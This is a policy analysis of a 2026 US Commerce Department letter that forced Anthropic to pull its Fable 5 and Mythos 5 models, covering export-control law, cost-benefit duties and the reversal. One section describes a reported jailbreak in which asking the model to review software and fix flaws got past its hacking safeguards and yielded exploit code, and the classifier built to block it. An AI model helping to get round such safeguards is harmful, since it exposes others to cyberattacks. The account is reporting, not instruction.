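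The 30 days were a compromise. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, reports that the draft Trump shelved in May allowed up to 90 days and that some industry officials wanted 14. Nobody appears to have published an estimate of what the extra days would cost developers, or of what testers might find in 90 days that they would miss in 14.

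The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licensing requirement, but another clause preserves every power that agencies already had by law, including Commerce's power over exports. Heath (2026), in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, objected on 8 June that the order rested on broad executive discretion and sought to bypass ordinary rulemaking and accountability. On 12 June, Commerce used a power that fitted Heath's description better than the order did.

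### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable was for the general public and had safeguards that blocked hacking tasks, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to a few trusted organisations for defensive security work. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to the company who said Anthropic had told the government about the launch several times and officials had not objected.

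On the evening of Thursday 11 June, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told officials that its researchers had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards. At least five other companies also called officials. According to Anthropic's side, at 1 p.m. on Friday the government gave the company 90 minutes to withdraw both models, citing a "national security threat" that it did not describe. A formal letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., and users lost access by about 10 p.m.

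In the letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. He did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to a Bloomberg report in News Times, *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Americans could still use the models under the letter's terms, but foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign staff, could not without a licence. Anthropic had no way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone and kept selling its older ones.

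### How the models came back

On 26 June, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to a list of organisations and their foreign employees. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reported that the list included more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. Lutnick wrote that Commerce had evaluated "diversion risks", the chance that a controlled product reaches the wrong people, and that suitable safeguards were in place. He also reserved the right to change the list at any time, according to *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (Axios, 2026).

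Four days later he ended the licence requirement for both models, 18 days after imposing it, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable returned worldwide on 1 July. A set of US organisations had regained access to Mythos, but Anthropic was still negotiating access for its other partners, including those abroad.

OpenAI also had to wait for permission. On the day of the partial relief, it released GPT-5.6 to a short list of government-approved partners, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. It had planned an open launch, but the government asked it to start with a limited one. The administration cleared a broad release about 12 days later, according to Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. No one has reported that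 OpenAI received a formal order, but it had just seen what happened to Anthropic, and a person familiar with the matter had told Axios that companies would no longer dare to cross the White House.

The administration finished the voluntary framework on 1 August and kept it secret. A month later, the campaign group Protect Democracy sued for information about the framework's contents, the participating companies and its legal basis (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, according to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026), so outsiders can't tell what evidence would lead officials to hold back a model.

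### The evidence about the jailbreak

The government made its case mainly through officials' remarks. David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote on X that a trusted partner had bypassed the guardrails separating Fable from Mythos's full hacking abilities. By his account in Tom's Hardware, the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and imposed the controls "reluctantly" when he refused. According to Rozenshtein, Sacks claimed that the jailbreak could make a "cyber weapon" operable.

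Officials reportedly also suspected that a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak. The reports did not include the basis for this suspicion, and Anthropic said officials had never raised it with the company (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*).

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), issued on the day of the shutdown, said the government had provided only verbal evidence. As Anthropic understood it, the technique amounted to asking Fable to read a particular piece of software and fix any flaws. Fable had found a few minor flaws that were already known. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) added that in one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, which the first statement had not mentioned.

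Anthropic then tried the same tasks on weaker models, and several, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. All eight models it tested on the exploit could reproduce the code, even its small Claude Haiku 4.5. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, saw Amazon's report at Anthropic's invitation. She told Axios that the researchers had asked questions any normal defender would ask. She thought the government's response was "way out of line" with the report.

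The comparison with weaker models is the best evidence that either side has published. It suggests that Amazon's researchers had not unlocked anything unusual, but it does not rule out that a more persistent attacker could have used a similar technique to reach abilities that only Mythos had. Anthropic replied that the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and others had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of hacking tasks. But it also expects someone to find one eventually. The government therefore had some reason to worry about Fable, but it has shown the public little reason why the model had to go offline that Friday.

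Anthropic responded to the complaint by training a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases, but it also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. According to Anthropic, testers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which is part of the department that removed the model, Commerce, agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

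### What the shutdown cost

The government does not appear to have published any figure for the probability of an attack, the damage it might do or the benefits users would lose. On 18 June, two Democratic and two Republican members of the House wrote to Lutnick asking for the "standards, criteria, and evidentiary thresholds" behind the decision. Their 12 questions included whether other models had the same ability and whether Anthropic had been able to fix the problem first, but not what the shutdown would cost (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). Commerce does not appear to have published a reply.

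The only estimate of the financial effect seems to be *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026), by the forecasting company FutureSearch. It compares forecasts for Anthropic from before and after the order.

| Forecast | Before the order | After the order |
|---|---|---|
| Annual rate of revenue in May 2027 | $93 billion | $93 billion |
| Chance of selling shares to the public by 21 May 2027 | 88% | 78% |
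| Market value 90 days after the sale, pessimistic case | $750 billion | $627 billion |

The revenue forecast did not change, partly because Anthropic's coding business ran on older models that the order did not cover. FutureSearch's pessimistic estimate of the company's value, which it gave a 10 percent chance of being too high, fell by $123 billion. That was a forecast of one bad outcome, not a loss anyone had suffered. After Commerce lifted the controls, the estimate recovered to about $720 billion, and Anthropic priced its shares on 18 November, about four weeks earlier than FutureSearch had expected.

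These figures concern one company's investors and leave out its customers. For a rough estimate of the loss to users, suppose that 10 million people used Fable and that going back to an older model cost each of them $13 a month, the upper estimate derived from Caoui's figures for being three months behind. Eighteen days without Fable would then cost them about $78 million. If businesses lost somewhat more, the total might be $200 million.

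With a $10 billion cyberattack as the feared event, and a shutdown that halves the risk, the break-even probability would be:

p* = $0.2 billion / (0.5 × $10 billion) = 4 percent

If attackers could do nearly the same damage with other models, the shutdown might remove only 1 percent of the risk. The threshold would then be 200 percent, so the shutdown could not be worth its cost. Whether the shutdown could do any good therefore depended on what GPT-5.5 and Kimi could do. Officials could have written this calculation on one page, even that Friday, and seen which fact to check first.

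The calculation leaves out some important losses. Defenders who were using Mythos to find flaws had to stop or use something weaker. Commerce's order covered Mythos even though the complaint concerned Fable's safeguards. Allied governments learned that Washington could cut off tools they relied on, and politicians in France and Britain called for less dependence on American technology in response. Fortune (2026) quoted the cloud analyst David Linthicum, who expected a "chilling effect" on research as other developers became wary of losing billions in the same way. In October, Anthropic warned investors that government actions could reduce its revenue and harm its reputation, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

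### Why duties to count costs had so little hold

Lutnick's letter was addressed to one company, so Order 12866 did not apply to it. Such a letter would normally also fall outside the ten-for-one regulatory budget, which has a separate exemption for national security functions. A general rule on exporting civilian AI models would have needed an analysis under Order 12866.

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts export control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act's provisions on public comment, hearings and judicial review, so Anthropic could not ask a judge to apply the usual "arbitrary or capricious" test.

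The 2018 Act has its own cost duty, declaring that the United States should use export controls only after "full consideration of the impact on the economy" and only to the extent necessary. Lutnick may have considered the impact privately, but the Act excludes ordinary judicial review, so a developer has no practical way to make a secretary show that they considered it.

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which privately notifies a company that it needs a licence to export something, effective immediately. Commerce had often sent such letters to companies that sell chips to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* describes the breadth of the Anthropic letter as unprecedented.

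A company can still argue that Commerce violated the Constitution or exceeded its powers under the 2018 Act, though courts seldom accept the latter argument where Congress has excluded ordinary review. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, nevertheless sued in Washington on 23 June and asked a judge to cancel the order, as The Next Web (2026) reported. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, so the court may never decide whether they were lawful.

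### Whether remote use of a model is an export

When people use Fable, the model's weights stay on servers that Anthropic controls, and users only send questions and get answers. Commerce needed to treat that exchange as an export, even when the user was a foreigner in California.

Under the export regulations, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States counts as an export to that person's home country. An Anthropic engineer from Canada who works directly with the weights probably receives controlled technology, if the weights are controlled at all. It is much less clear that a Canadian customer receives controlled technology by asking Fable a question.

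Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* gives several reasons to doubt that access to a model is an export. Commerce explained in 2016 that potential access to technology does not by itself count as a release. It has also traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. The rule on foreigners in the United States excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though skilled engineers can sometimes recover the source code from it. Rozenshtein adds that the House passed the Remote Access Security Act in January to extend export controls to remote use. Its supporters presumably thought that existing law did not go that far.

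Commerce could reply that a model's answers reveal the technology behind it. In a process called distillation, a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. Rozenshtein suggests another argument, that some answers might themselves be controlled technology if they contain the information needed to build a hacking tool. That would justify controls on dangerous answers, but Lutnick's letter restricted all foreign use of the models, including help with a school essay.

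The letter also relied on a regulation about military intelligence in a limited group of countries, including China and Russia, yet it applied to every foreign national. Commerce's position therefore looks weak for ordinary users inside the United States and uncertain for those abroad. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, attributes the difficulty to rules written for items that cross borders, while officials now want to control who can use a capability. If Congress passes the remote access bill, this objection would largely disappear, and Commerce could refuse models by letter with much less legal risk.

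### Weak duties or diverted decisions

The duties to count costs did not apply to the letter, so the case cannot show how well they restrain a determined government where they do apply. It does show that their reach is limited, but that was already clear from the text of the orders. The administration had promised to cut regulation, required ten repeals for each new rule and called off an earlier AI order to protect the country's lead, yet it withdrew the country's most advanced public model within days of its launch.

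On the opposite reading, heavy duties on ordinary regulation push decisions into channels that require almost no evidence. A general rule restricting AI models must pass White House review, the regulatory budget and the courts, while a letter avoids nearly all of that. *Legal Considerations* warns that Commerce may be limited to one-off private directives unless the government is willing to consider broader safety rules.

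The best evidence for that reading is Commerce's announcement in May 2025 that it would rescind a Biden-era export rule that put the weights of some advanced models on the control list. Commerce said the rule would have "stifled American innovation". Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* points out that the administration had also dropped a scheme for collecting developers' safety test results. In both cases the administration removed general rules partly because of their cost to industry. When a danger seemed to appear, officials had a report from a rival company and a legal tool meant for individual exporters.

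However, disliking regulation is different from having a legal duty to analyse it. Trump could have waived the duties for an AI rule at any time. Officials also had two months to prepare the August framework, with no emergency, and chose to keep it secret, which suggests they valued their freedom to decide case by case. Before the ten-for-one requirement existed, earlier administrations also used private letters for chips because letters are fast. Even without cost duties, Commerce could hardly have written a general rule in the day between Amazon's call and the shutdown.

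Better evidence could separate the two readings.

| Evidence | If the duties are weak | If the duties divert decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce's internal records from June | Officials never discussed the duties | Officials considered a rule but chose a letter to avoid the analysis |
| A general rule on exporting AI models | Commerce issues it with a thin analysis | The rule stalls over its analysis or offsets |
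| A White House exemption for all AI safety rules | Commerce sends as many letters as before | Published rules replace many of the letters |

Based on what is public so far, cost-benefit duties probably played a small part in officials' decision to use a letter. The administration's wider hostility to general AI rules probably played a larger part, since it left officials with few other tools. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) reported in late June that some in the industry were yearning for Biden-style regulation. A published rule might mean more paperwork for companies, but they would know what it required and could challenge it.

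### Why the controls ended so quickly

The government reversed itself sooner than some observers expected. On 18 June, FutureSearch's median forecast for Fable's return was 22 July, three weeks later than the actual date. Economic losses may have influenced the reversal through political pressure, even though they had no legal force. Rozenshtein wrote on 15 June that the government wanted to end the ban quickly because a long one could shake confidence in the whole US AI industry. Allied governments were complaining, and US companies wanted Mythos back.

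But Anthropic had also given the government much of what it wanted. Sacks had said from the start that the government should lift the controls once the company fixed the jailbreak, and the new classifier did that. Anthropic also promised to give officials earlier access to its most capable models, assign staff to work with government testers and provide computing power for their research. The quick reversal is therefore consistent with officials caring only about safety and getting their fix, but also with their looking for a respectable way out.

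The sequence in which the models returned is weak evidence of what officials wanted. Fable had far more customers, so officials who mainly wanted to limit the commercial damage would have released it first. Lutnick began with Mythos, which had fewer safeguards but went to organisations the government had approved. That fits a concern about who could use the technology, although it also restored the tools that American defenders missed most. The date the classifier passed the government's tests would be better evidence. Political pressure probably mattered if Lutnick lifted the controls before the tests were finished, and probably did not matter much if he waited a week after a clear result.

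Economic pressure almost certainly affected Anthropic. The company had recently filed to go public, and Bove notes that investors would worry about a government that could switch off its models at will. Anthropic therefore had a strong reason to make concessions even if it thought the jailbreak was trivial. A small developer in the same position would have had no more legal protection, and would not have had allied governments and a hundred large companies asking for its model back.
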